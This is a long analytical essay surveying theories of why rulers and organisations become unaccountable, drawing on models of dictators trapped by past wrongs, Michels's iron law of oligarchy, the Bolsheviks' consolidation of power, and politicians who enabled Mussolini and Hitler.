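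A ruler's character enters Basu's model through the assumption that the first small wrong causes him less remorse than the extra chance of office is worth to him. A leader with stronger scruples would never take the first step, and would retire with a clean record however dangerous the later steps were. Someone who sincerely wanted to remain accountable might well be such a leader. The model therefore shows how circumstances can lead a ruler to go much further than he intended, but only after he has once been willing to cheat to stay in office. Basu claims only that rulers tend to become trapped in this way.

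### Why the same ruler can end up moderate or repressive

In Basu's model, a ruler can only get worse, but some dictators improve. *Dictators Walking the Mogadishu Line* (Larcom, Sarr and Willems, 2016) tries to explain both patterns with one model. Its dictator has a fixed income that he can spend on himself or on repression. Both kinds of spending add to a stock of past wrongs, which fades as people forgive or forget. In the main simulation, 60% of the stock carries over from one period to the next.

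An opposition forms once the dictator's stock of past wrongs passes a threshold called the Mogadishu line, after a term for the point at which peacekeepers start to fight. The dictator does not know where the line is. Unless he is a sadist, he has no reason to repress anyone before he reaches it, so he takes a little more money each year and finds out what he can get away with. Once he crosses it, his opponents may overthrow him and punish him for his whole record, and repression lowers the chance that they will succeed.

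Repression benefits a ruler more when his record is worse, because he would be punished more severely if overthrown. Suppose repression would cut his risk of being overthrown from 50% to 30%. If the punishment would mean a loss of 10, repression reduces his expected loss by 2, but if it would mean a loss of 100, repression reduces it by 20. The repression then adds to his record, which makes further repression worthwhile. As a result, the model has two steady states, one with light repression and a short record and one with heavy repression and a long record, and a critical level between them. A ruler who meets opposition while his record is below that level moderates his conduct, but one who meets it after passing that level becomes a tyrant.

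In Larcom and colleagues' model, a ruler can become trapped without being short-sighted. He knows that he might go too far, takes the risk because he might not, and regrets it if he does. In one simulation they compare two dictators, one of whom is greedier and enjoys cruelty. The greedier one ends up milder because his people resist him early, while the other gets away with enough at first to become trapped.

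Robert Mugabe, their example of a ruler who got worse, came to power in Zimbabwe in 1980 preaching reconciliation between black and white citizens. In his first decade, high-school enrolment rose from 2% to 70% and literacy from 45% to 80%. But in the same years his government killed supporters of his rival Joshua Nkomo in a campaign known as Gukurahundi, and nobody held him to account. His rule became much more repressive after the Movement for Democratic Change emerged as a strong opposition party. Jonathan Moyo, his former spokesman, said that Gukurahundi hung over Mugabe's head and partly explained his need to stay in office until he died. In 2003 Mugabe told a former minister how much he had enjoyed the early days.

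Jerry Rawlings, by contrast, gave up power. After he seized control of Ghana in December 1981, his government killed, tortured and arrested opponents and shut down the free press. Unrest at home and pressure from abroad soon followed. He later allowed elections under a constitution with a two-term limit, and he obeyed that limit in 2000. His old rival John Kufuor won the election, in the country's first peaceful transfer of power since independence, and no one ever prosecuted Rawlings.

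The cases fit the model less neatly than this suggests. In its basic version, a ruler who isn't a sadist represses nobody until a serious opposition forms, yet Gukurahundi came more than a decade before the Movement for Democratic Change. Mugabe is also a poor example of a man whose good intentions gave way, because he was already killing his rival's supporters when foreigners admired him. His case is better evidence that a ruler who has already killed finds it hard to stop. The model can explain why Rawlings used less violence but, as Larcom and colleagues acknowledge, not why he held elections. Nobody can observe the Mogadishu line or the critical level directly, so one can always say afterwards that a ruler who improved met opposition in time.

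The model makes one prediction that researchers can check without knowing where those levels are. A ruler with more divertible funds, such as oil revenue or aid that he can spend as he likes, can afford more repression. The extra money lowers the critical level, so he is more likely to become trapped, and it makes the repressive steady state worse. With little enough money, that steady state disappears and every ruler ends up moderate.

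Larcom and colleagues note that aid to Zimbabwe rose from $26 million in 1979 to $849 million in 1984, in 2011 dollars, as donors rewarded Mugabe's promising start. Aid to Kenya fell from $2 billion in 1989 to $442 million in 1999, while President Daniel arap Moi became less repressive. But aid to Zimbabwe started from almost nothing because the country had been under sanctions before independence, and the end of the Cold War changed much in Kenya besides aid. They also cite Lei and Michaels's finding that oilfield discoveries make armed conflict more likely, especially in countries that had armed conflict in the previous decade. That is closer to a test, though it concerns wars rather than the conduct of particular rulers.

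### From fear to bad advice

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, argue that a trapped ruler's fear also ruins his judgment by changing whom he listens to. They call the result a degenerate autocracy.

In their model, the ruler does not know whether she is vulnerable or safe. A cautious policy protects her but requires a sacrifice, while a risky one requires none but removes her from power if she is vulnerable. She can appoint an adviser who is better at judging the situation, but she does not know whether he secretly favours the opposition. If he does, he can tell her she is safe when she is vulnerable, hoping for a reward from whoever replaces her.

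A competent adviser is more dangerous because he can better tell when a betrayal would work. Suppose the ruler is vulnerable 30% of the time. If an adviser who is right 90% of the time sees signs of danger, he can be 79% sure that she is vulnerable. An adviser who is right only 60% of the time can be just 39% sure, so betrayal is much riskier for him and he is more likely to stay loyal. But he also gives much worse advice, because he misses the danger 40% of the time when it exists.

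How a ruler weighs loyalty against competence depends on what she would suffer if she fell. Repression makes a challenge less likely in the next period. But a fallen ruler with a history of repression is a greater threat to her successor, who therefore has more reason to execute her. Each round of repression makes losing power more dangerous for her and strengthens her preference for loyalty over competence. Egorov and Sonin point out that Vladimir Putin has appointed as many as seven of his former bodyguards to high office, and that before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 he ignored expert advice unless it fully supported his plan.

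Unlike the other two models, this account explains how bad information can defeat a ruler's good intentions even if she keeps them, because she no longer learns what her policies do. It may also help to explain disasters such as Mao's Great Leap Forward, which ended in mass famine.

However, the evidence for the theory is mostly a list of disasters, such as Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait and the Argentine junta's invasion of the Falklands. Choosing cases by their outcome leaves out frightened rulers whose loyal advisers did no great harm, and Egorov and Sonin accept that each of these decisions could be justified beforehand. They also discuss an apparent exception, Francisco Franco, who appointed competent reformers in Spain between 1957 and 1959. He did so after repression had fallen sharply, as their theory would predict.

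### What happens to rulers who leave

All three models assume that losing power is dangerous, and more dangerous for rulers with worse records. Goemans (2008) found in *Which Way Out?* that the danger depends heavily on how a ruler leaves office. About 8% of leaders who left regularly, such as after an election or at the end of a term, ended up in exile, in prison or dead, compared with about 80% of those who left irregularly, such as through a coup.

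The risks also differ by region. According to Democratic Audit's *It’s distasteful* (2016), 23% of African rulers who lost power after the Cold War went into exile, around 8% went to jail and 5% were killed. In non-Western countries as a whole, about 6.5% of the rulers who left power after 1989 went to jail and 2% were killed.

These figures support the premise that rulers have good reason to fear being overthrown. They give less support to the idea that rulers cannot safely leave voluntarily, since about eleven in twelve of those who left in a regular way escaped all three fates. But rulers who leave on schedule probably have cleaner records than those who have to be forced out, so their safety doesn't show that Mugabe would have been safe if he had retired in 2000. A proper test would compare rulers with equally bad records who left in different ways. *The Stakes of Losing Office, Term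 Limits and Democracy* (2010) takes a step toward this by arguing that what a president stands to lose helps explain whether he respects a term limit.

A ruler's fate may also affect others. *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, 2009) presents a dataset on the leaders of 188 countries from 1875 to 2004 and reports that transitions to democracy since the 1970s were more likely to fail where new governments punished the old autocrats. Fear of punishment may have driven the old regime's supporters to fight back. Another possible explanation is that the most bitter transitions were more likely both to end in punishment and to fail.

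If past wrongs do trap rulers, their conduct should get worse the longer they stay in power. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita tested for this decline in country data, taking into account the size of the leader's winning coalition. They found that over time leaders provide fewer total benefits, public goods and freedoms, and that private rewards make up a larger share of what remains. These changes are statistically significant but small compared with the differences between countries with large and small coalitions, so a democrat who has been in office for ten years is still more like a newly elected one than like a dictator.

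The trap would produce this decline, but Melnick and colleagues attribute it to growing security. In the original selectorate model, a new leader learns at once whom she can trust, but in theirs she learns gradually. Two of the 21 ministers in Fidel Castro's first cabinet were gone by the end of 1959, and four more lost their posts in 1960. Early supporters know they may be dropped too, so a new leader has to pay them well.

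A simplified version of their model shows how this changes. Suppose half of a new leader's supporters are untrustworthy, but she doesn't yet know which half. Each year she has a 20% chance of identifying any given untrustworthy supporter, and half of the replacements will also prove untrustworthy. A typical supporter then has a 10% chance of dismissal in the first year. After ten years, the chance has fallen to about 3.5%. The survivors expect to share in the rewards for as long as she rules, so they will stay for less money and are more willing to suppress a revolt, and she can give less to everyone.

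In this model, a leader governs worse as she becomes more secure, whereas the trap models predict that she governs worse because she has more to fear. The finding that democratic leaders decline too favours the security explanation, because most of them can expect a comfortable retirement. A trap may still exist in the minority of cases where a ruler has committed serious crimes, and an average across all leaders could easily hide it. Neither explanation requires the leader's aims to change.

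### Whether a safe exit would help

If rulers cling to power because they are afraid to leave, a promise of safety might persuade some to go. Larcom and colleagues think such a promise should be able to work, because a trapped dictator is unhappy where he is. Exile used to offer that safety. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, describes how Ferdinand Marcos retired to Hawaii, Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti to the French Riviera and Idi Amin of Uganda to Saudi Arabia. According to *I’ll Be Back?*, exile has been the second most common fate of former leaders over the past 140 years.

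Others doubt that such offers matter. (Roughly) Daily (2023) quotes the economist Branko Milanovic, who thinks that dictators crave power itself and have no exit once they reach the top. The rulers who did go into exile count against the strongest form of his claim, but many of them had already lost. Amin fled in 1979 as Tanzanian troops and Ugandan rebels marched on his capital. When Muammar Gaddafi faced a similar threat in 2011, Krcmaric notes, he fought to the death although several states had offered him sanctuary. Exile may therefore do more to shorten a ruler's last battle than to let him leave years earlier, when he first felt trapped.

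Shortening a war still does a lot of good. Debs and Goemans, in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, argue that leaders are more willing to make peace when they have less to lose by leaving office. But *I'll Be Back?* compares countries whose leaders escaped abroad with countries whose leaders were killed, and links exile to more political instability afterwards. A tyrant's departure also doesn't guarantee a better successor. Milton Obote, who followed Amin in Uganda, may have been responsible for even more deaths.

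The main objection to safe exits is that they reward crime. Basu half-jokingly suggests offering dictators a castle on a Pacific island, then points out that people with no interest in power might become tyrants to get it. To show how serious this problem is, the table uses the three-term example above and gives the amount of wrongdoing each type of ruler would choose under different guarantees.

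| Guarantee | Short-sighted ruler, first term | Short-sighted ruler, second term | Far-sighted ruler, first term | Far-sighted ruler, second term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| **Partial: leaving is never worth less than 0** | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| **Full: leaving is always worth 5** | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

A full guarantee, which lets a criminal retire as comfortably as an honest leader, stops the short-sighted ruler from getting worse. But it also removes the far-sighted ruler's main reason for restraint, and his wrongdoing in the first term nearly quadruples, so the objection is right about rulers who plan ahead. A partial guarantee, which might spare a ruler prison or execution but take away his fortune and his freedom to return, does better in this example. The short-sighted ruler commits a third less wrongdoing in his second term, and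 the far-sighted one is not tempted because honest retirement is still much better. The exact figures depend on the numbers chosen, but the reasoning suggests that an exit should be better than a dictator's likely fate and worse than an honest leader's retirement.

It also matters when amnesty is available. *What shall we do with the bad dictator?* (Larcom, Sarr and Willems, 2013) describes foreign governments that threaten punishment to deter atrocities but, once the killing starts, may prefer to grant amnesty to end it. If they will grant it only when the killing is bad enough, a dictator who wants amnesty has a reason to kill more people. The International Criminal Court, founded in 2002, made it harder for governments to go back on the threat. Larcom and colleagues conclude that this should lead to fewer brutal rulers but make the remaining ones worse.

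The main example given for this model is the Ugandan warlord Joseph Kony, whose forces were fairly inactive until the International Criminal Court indicted him in 2005. He then rebuilt his army, refused to sign a peace treaty in 2008 unless the court dropped the charges, and launched an offensive that killed at least 800 people in three weeks. The sequence fits the model, but a single case can't show that the indictment caused his return to violence. If the model is right, the worst time to offer an amnesty is after a massacre, and a standing offer to rulers who leave early would be safer.

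An offer of asylum or amnesty faces a commitment problem, because the ruler gives up his power first and has to trust others to protect him afterwards. Charles Taylor left the presidency of Liberia in 2003 in return for asylum in Nigeria, which stopped the fighting at once and may have saved tens of thousands of lives. Nigeria later handed him over to an international court, which sentenced him to 50 years in prison. Other rulers still accepted offers after that. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia fled to Saudi Arabia in 2011, and Ali Abdullah Saleh of Yemen gave up power in 2012 in return for an amnesty. Larcom and colleagues suggest that even an unreliable promise can be worth accepting, since it gives the ruler time and governments have seldom broken such promises.

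## The view that organisations and revolutions concentrate power whoever leads them

In *Political Parties*, published in German in 1911, the sociologist Robert Michels argued that a leader can become irremovable simply because the people he leads cannot manage without him, even if he has bribed no generals and has no crimes to hide. His main example was the German Social Democratic Party, the first socialist party in the world to reach a million members. It condemned the rule of the few and claimed to govern itself democratically. If a small group controlled even that party, organisations that had never tried to prevent such control were unlikely to avoid it.

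Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) points out that Michels was an active member of the party from 1902 to 1907. According to Drochon's *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy*, he believed that its leaders ruled with the best intentions, but that the logic of organisation perverted those intentions.

### How a servant becomes a leader

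Workers organise because a single worker is helpless against an employer. But a large membership cannot govern itself by discussion, so it has to appoint delegates. If each of 10,000 members spoke for one minute, a debate would take nearly seven days without a break.

At first they control these delegates closely. *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from Michels's book, describes leagues of Italian farm workers that required a four-fifths majority to elect a chief. He needed written authority signed by every member before he could negotiate over wages. Anyone could inspect the accounts, partly so that ordinary members would learn enough to take over from him. Some early English trade unions chose their delegates by lot or in rotation.

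These controls stop working as the work gets harder. A delegate who has to argue about labour law or sit on a parliamentary committee needs knowledge that choosing people by lot cannot guarantee, so the organisation begins to train specialists. The Social Democrats opened a school for officials in Berlin in 1906. Of the 141 students Michels counted for 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found jobs in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 had to go back to manual work. The school was meant to serve the members, but it also created a group of people whose careers depended on holding office.

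Specialists then gain control of information and appointments. They know the party's business, run its newspapers and travel at its expense to make their case. Michels found that in parts of Germany, local leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to the party congress, and members rarely noticed. When a youth movement formed outside their control, the party and union leaders took charge of it through a committee on which they outnumbered the young socialists two to one.

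Members meanwhile come to depend on their leaders. Michels estimated that between a thirtieth and a tenth of a party's voters joined a local branch, and far fewer went to meetings. Members who disliked a leader's conduct still had to consider who could replace him, and leaders exploited this by threatening to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialists in the Italian parliament resigned after rejecting a general strike that the party's rank and file supported. Voters re-elected all but three of them. Michels took this as proof that the deputies were indispensable, but the voters may have agreed with them about the strike.

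In the last stage, leaders stop distinguishing the cause from their own position. A former factory worker on a party salary lives differently from the people he represents, and he would lose that life if the party collapsed or dismissed him. He starts to judge every policy by whether it keeps the organisation safe. Michels summed up this attitude as "Le Parti, c'est moi", adapting a saying attributed to Louis XIV. He later applied the same reasoning to the First World War, arguing that Europe's socialist parties did not oppose it, although their doctrine required them to, because resistance would have put the parties themselves at risk.

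Such a leader never has to decide to betray anyone. He can sincerely go on believing that he serves the workers, because he thinks they would be lost without the party, and the party without him.

### A tendency rather than a law

Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy and summed it up in the phrase "Who says organization, says oligarchy." The English translation overstates his claim. Drochon points out that the German original refers only to a *tendency* towards oligarchy. A tendency fits the claim that structure makes unaccountable rule more likely, without implying, as an iron law would, that structure determines it.

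The sociologist Max Weber, Michels's mentor, sent him several objections in December 1910, including that domination usually runs in both directions. A shoemaker has power over Weber because he knows how to make shoes, but Weber also has power over the shoemaker as a paying customer. Party members likewise pay dues and vote, so officials have to give them some of what they want. Michels had assumed that the workers wanted revolution and that cautious leaders were betraying them. Drochon suggests that if most members preferred higher wages and better housing, the leaders who turned to reform may have been following them.

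Michels's experience of the party may also have misled him. He had been active in Marburg, a small university town where craftsmen dominated the local branch. Many of its members were printers, who tended to defer to educated men like him. Weber thought industrial workers in the big cities were more defiant.

A larger problem is that an oligarchy inside a party is not yet authoritarian power over a country. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected in 1989 that even if every party is an oligarchy, voters can remove one set of oligarchs by electing another. Michels had come close to this point himself in the 1915 English edition of his book, which said that people's growing ability to criticise their leaders and competition between parties could soften oligarchy. He had dropped both points by 1925, when he was moving towards Italian Fascism. Michels meant his law of oligarchy to cover every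 organisation, which today would include AI companies, but oligarchy within an organisation leads to authoritarian rule over a country only where that organisation has no rivals left.

### The printers' union with two parties

The best-known exception to the iron law of oligarchy is the International Typographical Union, which represented printers in North America. The union had two permanent parties that fought real elections, and control of its offices often changed hands. According to McGovern (2010), in *The young Lipset on the iron law of oligarchy*, the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset became interested in the union because, as a socialist student, he had wondered why left-wing governments so often failed to carry out their reforms.

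Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman published their study, *Union Democracy*, in 1956. Lipset (1988) later described how they sampled print shops in New York rather than individuals, which let them compare men of similar backgrounds who worked in very different surroundings, such as large and small shops. They interviewed 434 ordinary members, as well as shop representatives and the leaders of both parties. They found large and consistent differences in behaviour between men who had similar personal traits but worked in different surroundings.

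The three sociologists accepted that most unions drift towards oligarchy. Jorrat's *"Union Democracy", a Limited Replication* sets out their general account, in which officials have a near-monopoly of political skill and of the union's means of communication, while most members are apathetic. Officials also have much higher status than they had as workers. They have a reason to get rid of free elections, which could send them back to the shop floor.

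Officials of the printers' union had little to lose by leaving office, unlike Basu's trapped rulers. Printers had similar incomes and considerable standing, so an official who lost an election returned to a respected trade among people he knew. Printers also spent much of their free time together and ran their own clubs, where they could learn to speak and organise without the leadership's help. The union had grown out of local unions that valued their independence. Its laws and customs treated opposition as legitimate, and each party within it was eager to expose the other's misconduct.

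Lipset and his colleagues did not claim that any single condition was decisive. *Union democracy*, AcaWiki's summary of their book, notes that their method could not measure how much each condition contributed, and that nobody can be sure how far the findings apply to other organisations.

Jorrat's 1970s study of a printers' union in Córdoba, Argentina, helps with both problems. Its members were also fairly equal in skill, income and status, and they too were more active in the union if they mixed socially with other printers. Yet one group had always controlled the union, so equality among members was not enough to sustain a two-party system. The main structural difference he found was that the American union had many posts independent of its central leadership, especially in the "chapels", the union's units within print shops. In Córdoba, power came almost entirely from a person's place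 in the administration. The comparison doesn't prove that independent posts made the difference, because the two countries also had different laws and politics. Jorrat also wondered whether "oligarchy" was the right word for Córdoba, since rival currents competed within the ruling group.

Strauss (1991), in *Union Democracy*, reviewed later research on unions and concluded that oligarchy is not inevitable. He described several partly fictional local unions, based on ones he had studied. One has 3,000 factory workers and only about 3% attend meetings, but different people handle grievances and internal business, factions compete, and incumbents often lose elections. Another has 700 construction workers and better attendance, but a single agent negotiates contracts, calls strikes and decides who gets work. Some unions of this kind are quite autocratic. Michels thought that leaders' power grows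 in direct proportion to the size of the organisation. Strauss's examples suggest that the number of important jobs one person holds matters more than size.

Strauss's practical test is whether members can oppose their leaders without suffering serious consequences. The typographers did well by most measures of democracy, though he notes that they failed on access for women and minorities. He also thought that the state should protect members' basic rights where a union's own rules fail, but a party that has seized the state has no such authority above it.

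### What critics of the Bolsheviks predicted

In *Statism and Anarchy* (1873), the Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin argued that a workers' state would really be a government of former workers, who would look down on ordinary workers as soon as they took office. He believed that no dictatorship would end itself, even if its founders meant it to be temporary. Karl Marx copied out parts of the book and wrote scornful replies in the margins. He wrote that a worker who takes office is still a worker, just as a factory owner who becomes a town councillor is still a capitalist. Michels's evidence about party officials supports Bakunin, because a factory owner keeps his factory while he serves on the council, but a full-time official gives up his trade.

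In 1904 Leon Trotsky attacked Lenin's plan for a tightly centralised party of professional revolutionaries. He predicted that the party would act in place of the working class, the party's organisation in place of its members, the Central Committee in place of the organisation, and finally a dictator in place of the Central Committee. Trotsky joined Lenin's party in 1917 and became one of its most powerful leaders.

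Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-German Marxist who supported the Russian Revolution, criticised the Bolsheviks from a German prison in 1918. She argued that without elections, a free press and open debate, public life would die out and a few dozen party leaders would rule through a bureaucracy. She didn't expect perfect democracy from a government surrounded by enemies, but she feared that the Bolsheviks would turn measures forced on them by the emergency into permanent principles.

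### From October 1917 to the ban on factions

The Bolsheviks seized power in the October Revolution of 1917 in the name of the soviets, councils elected by workers and soldiers. Lenin had just written in *The State and Revolution* that workers should elect all officials, pay them a workman's wage and be able to recall them at any time.

On the night of the rising, a national congress of soviets voted for talks on a government of all the socialist parties. The Mensheviks, a rival Marxist party, and most of the Socialist Revolutionaries, who had wide support among peasants, then walked out in protest at the rising. Their walkout made a coalition harder, but the railway workers' union kept it possible by threatening to strike unless the parties negotiated. Lenin opposed any real compromise, and the talks failed. Five members of the Bolshevik Central Committee resigned in protest. Several ministers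 also resigned, warning that a purely Bolshevik government could survive only by political terror. Some Left Socialist Revolutionaries joined the government in December but left within months over the peace treaty with Germany.

Two days after the rising, Lenin's government issued a decree giving itself the power to close newspapers that called for resistance. Alexander Kerensky, the prime minister it had overthrown, was trying to retake the capital with Cossack troops, and many governments facing such an attack would have restricted the press. The government promised to lift the restrictions when order returned. Kerensky's attack soon failed, and some Bolsheviks and Left Socialist Revolutionaries then proposed repealing the decree. Lenin and Trotsky opposed them, and the soviets' executive committee voted to keep it.

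The government founded the Cheka, its political police, in December. Civil servants and bank employees were on strike and the new rulers faced plots, so they needed some means of keeping order, but it did not have to answer to the government rather than to the courts. In February 1918, as German troops advanced, the government authorised summary executions.

Of the Bolsheviks' measures, closing the Constituent Assembly was the least necessary. Before October 1917 they had attacked Kerensky's government for delaying elections to the assembly, which was to write a constitution. They won about a quarter of the vote in November, and the Socialist Revolutionaries won the most seats. The assembly met once, in January 1918, before the government shut it down. Lenin argued that the result misrepresented the voters because the Socialist Revolutionaries had drawn up their lists of candidates before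 their left wing broke away. Luxemburg replied that the obvious remedy was a new election.

Lenin also claimed that the soviets were a higher form of democracy than a parliament. But when the Mensheviks and Socialist Revolutionaries won soviet elections in some provincial towns in the spring of 1918, local Bolsheviks dissolved several of the soviets they had lost, refusing to accept defeat even under the system their party preferred.

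Full-scale civil war began that summer. Anti-Bolshevik armies held much of the country, foreign troops landed at several ports, and an assassin nearly killed Lenin in August. Any government that wanted to survive would have had to conscript soldiers and find food for the cities. The Bolsheviks went further and adopted mass terror as official policy in September, including taking and shooting hostages.

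The war also changed the party, much as Michels's theory would predict. Experienced members left the factories for the army and the administration, and Petrograd lost about two-thirds of its inhabitants between 1917 and 1920, so fewer workers remained who might have held the party to account. In 1919 a small Politburo took over the main decisions, and central offices increasingly filled local posts by appointment instead of letting members elect officials. The fighting may also have helped harsher people rise, a selection effect like the one Friedrich Hayek later described.

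However, the government allowed the Mensheviks and some Socialist Revolutionaries to operate again for periods during the war, and suppressed them for good only after it had won, so repression did not simply rise and fall with the danger.

The main fighting in European Russia ended in November 1920. In March 1921, sailors at the naval base of Kronstadt, who had been among the Bolsheviks' strongest supporters in 1917, rebelled. They demanded new soviet elections by secret ballot and freedom of speech for workers, peasants and left-wing parties. The government had some reason to act quickly, because the ice around the island would soon melt and make the fortress much harder to attack. But it demanded surrender instead of negotiating seriously, and the army stormed the base.

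The party's Tenth Congress was meeting at the same time. It made a large economic concession by ending the forced seizure of grain and letting peasants sell part of their crop. But it tightened political control within the party, banning organised factions and secretly giving the Central Committee the power to expel its own members by a two-thirds vote. Lenin thought that a party in retreat needed discipline. Karl Radek, another leading Bolshevik, told the congress that the rule might one day be used against those voting for it, but he supported it anyway.

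Joseph Stalin became general secretary in 1922 and used the post's control over appointments to build a following. Trotsky told a party congress in 1924 that nobody could be right against the party, and the party expelled him in 1927. He had predicted this kind of concentration of power more than twenty years earlier, but still helped to bring it about.

### Circumstances or design

Historians disagree about how to weigh these steps, as they do about Hitler's intentions. Richard Pipes argued in *The Russian Revolution* (1990) that October was a coup by a small group, that Lenin meant to rule alone from the start, and that terror was a policy rather than a response to the civil war. The order of events partly supports him. The full-scale civil war cannot have caused the rejection of a coalition, the creation of the Cheka or the closing of the assembly, because all three came before it.

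Alexander Rabinowitch reached a different conclusion from his detailed study of Petrograd. The party he described in 1917 was open, divided and responsive to its members, which is hard to reconcile with a single plan. In *The Bolsheviks in Power* (2007), he argued that neither ideology nor an established habit of dictatorship explains what happened in the first year. The leaders improvised to survive one crisis after another, while the party lost many of its best local organisers to government and military work. His evidence is stronger on how the party changed than as a defence of the leaders' decisions, because the prominent Bolsheviks who resigned in November 1917 saw another course and said where the leaders' choice would lead.

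Samuel Farber, a socialist, took a position between these two in *Before Stalinism* (1990). He accepted that war and economic collapse greatly damaged soviet democracy. But he argued that Lenin and most other Bolshevik leaders valued democratic institutions too little to defend them, and came to treat emergency measures as virtues. Other Bolsheviks proposed alternatives at the time. The spring of 1921 fits his account best, because the leaders made concessions on trade but refused to make similar ones in politics.

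Lenin's case is a poor test of whether circumstances can defeat good intentions. He wanted to benefit the workers, but within three months of taking power he closed an elected assembly in which his party was a minority. Either he never meant to let himself be removed from power, or he gave up that intention before the worst pressures began.

Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, who resigned from the Bolshevik Central Committee because they wanted to share power with other socialists, are a more informative case. Both soon returned to high office, Zinoviev running Petrograd and Kamenev running Moscow for a government that banned those same socialists. Their conduct fits the view that an organisation can change what its leaders are willing to do. But being willing to share power does not mean they were willing to lose it, and they may also have made peace with Lenin because his gamble had worked.

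### Why violent revolutions produce lasting dictatorships

Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way compared the Bolsheviks with other revolutionary governments in *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022). They asked why autocracies born in violent social revolutions last so much longer than most others, often despite famine, economic failure and foreign hostility.

In their explanation, a revolutionary government that seizes land, attacks the church or tries to spread its revolution abroad makes powerful enemies, who often respond with war. The war may destroy the new government. If it survives, the struggle leaves it with a ruling group too frightened of its enemies to split, and an army and police force that grew out of the revolutionary movement and remain loyal to it. The fighting also gives the government the means and the excuse to destroy rival parties, landowners, churches and other independent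 centres of power. Under these conditions, a party oligarchy gains authoritarian power over the whole country.

A loyal army also reduces the danger Svolik described from armed allies. Officers who fought for the revolution and expect to die if it fails have less reason to attempt a coup.

The long-lived revolutionary regimes that Levitsky and Way study include the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam, Cuba, Iran and Mexico, whose leaders had very different beliefs and personalities. Other radical governments fell because they provoked enemies they couldn't defeat. The Hungarian Soviet Republic of 1919 lasted about four months, the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia fell to a Vietnamese invasion in 1979, and an American-led invasion removed the first Taliban government in 2001. Bolivia's revolutionaries after 1952 and Guinea-Bissau's independence movement were more moderate. They provoked less resistance, built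 weaker ruling organisations and eventually lost power in military coups.

Intentions still matter in this account, because the sequence usually starts when leaders choose radical measures. Those who choose milder ones tend to end up with governments that are easier to overthrow. Structure matters most later, when a leader who now wants to relax control has inherited a police force, a frightened ruling group and a country with no legal opposition. Generous aims can lead to the same sequence, since land reform intended to help the poor may provoke a war as surely as a plan for one-party rule.

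Levitsky and Way study only autocracies, so they can explain why some last longer than others, but not how often revolutions lead to autocracy. A revolutionary party can lose power peacefully, as the Sandinistas did in Nicaragua. They took over by force in 1979 and fought a long war against rebels armed by the United States, but they allowed opposition parties, private business and the Catholic Church to survive, and they handed over the government after losing an election in 1990. Their leader, Daniel Ortega, won back the presidency in the 2006 election and then dismantled the limits on his power without a revolution.

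## The view that the leader's character and choices decide

Daniel Ortega could have tried to keep power in 1990, when his party still controlled Nicaragua's army. Those who emphasise leaders' character and choices point to moments like this, when one person's decision seems to determine whether a country has accountable government. They accept that supporters, past crimes and party organisations put pressure on leaders, but deny that this pressure determines what leaders do.

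This view needs evidence that different people in similar positions acted differently, for reasons their positions do not explain. If one president respects an election and another cancels it, but only the second has a loyal army, the army may explain the difference better than the presidents' characters do. A leader's decision to give up power is also weak evidence for this view if nobody in his place could have kept it.

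### Choices that brought democracies down

Juan Linz made the classic case for this view in *The Breakdown of Democratic Regimes* (1978), which he edited with Alfred Stepan. He grew up in Germany and Spain as democracy collapsed in both. He described events such as Hitler's takeover as the end of a longer process (quoted in Gerschewski and Stefes, *Crisis in Autocratic Regimes*, 2017), which means many people had earlier chances to stop them.

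Most struggling democracies have enemies who would destroy them if they could. According to Dix's review, *Democracy in Latin America*, Linz and most of his contributors thought whether a democracy survives depends on how everyone else behaves, especially the "semi-loyal" opposition, politicians who claim to support democracy but excuse or work with people who break its rules.

Juan Francisco Fuentes gives an example from Spain in his prologue to *La quiebra de las democracias* (2021), a Spanish edition of Linz's part of the book. In May 1936, President Manuel Azaña wanted to make Indalecio Prieto, a moderate socialist, prime minister. Francisco Largo Caballero, who led the socialists in parliament, blocked the appointment, and the army rebelled two months later. One of Largo Caballero's closest allies later asked whether they had not been barbarians, and admitted that they had wanted the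 republic to collapse sooner so that a revolution could follow.

Prieto and Largo Caballero belonged to the same party and faced the same crisis, so comparing them is close to a fair test of the view. But they led different factions, and officers were already plotting when Prieto declined the post. Linz himself was cautious about a similar proposal, a temporary dictatorship under Azaña with the support of moderates on both sides. He thought it might "possibly" have prevented the civil war, though it would have done so by suspending accountable government.

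Several of Linz's contributors described politicians who had strong reasons to abandon democracy. In Argentina, an electoral reform of 1912 left the Conservatives with almost no chance of winning. In Colombia in the 1940s, the growth of the mostly Liberal cities threatened to make the Conservatives a permanent minority. A party in that position may turn against elections no matter who leads it.

Venezuela is better evidence for Linz. After 1945 the country adopted political rules that rewarded mass organisation and frightened groups that could not compete under them. After 1958 the main party, Acción Democrática, chose to treat the same groups differently. It gave guarantees to the army, the Church, business and the opposition, and democracy survived. But the party's leaders had lived through a coup in 1948, so their choice may reflect that experience rather than better character.

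### Politicians who let autocrats in

Would-be autocrats often need help from established politicians. In *How Democracies Die*, Levitsky and Ziblatt (2018) argue that party leaders usually have the power to admit or exclude them. An outsider builds a passionate following, and a weakened party allies with him to borrow his voters, expecting to control him. Levitsky and Ziblatt think party leaders should instead expel or isolate him early and, if necessary, unite with their usual rivals against him.

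In Italy, Prime Minister Giovanni Giolitti included the Fascists in his electoral alliance in 1921, which gave Mussolini seats and respectability. In Germany, the former chancellor Franz von Papen helped arrange Hitler's appointment in January 1933. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette, he assured worried conservatives that within two months they would have pushed Hitler into a corner.

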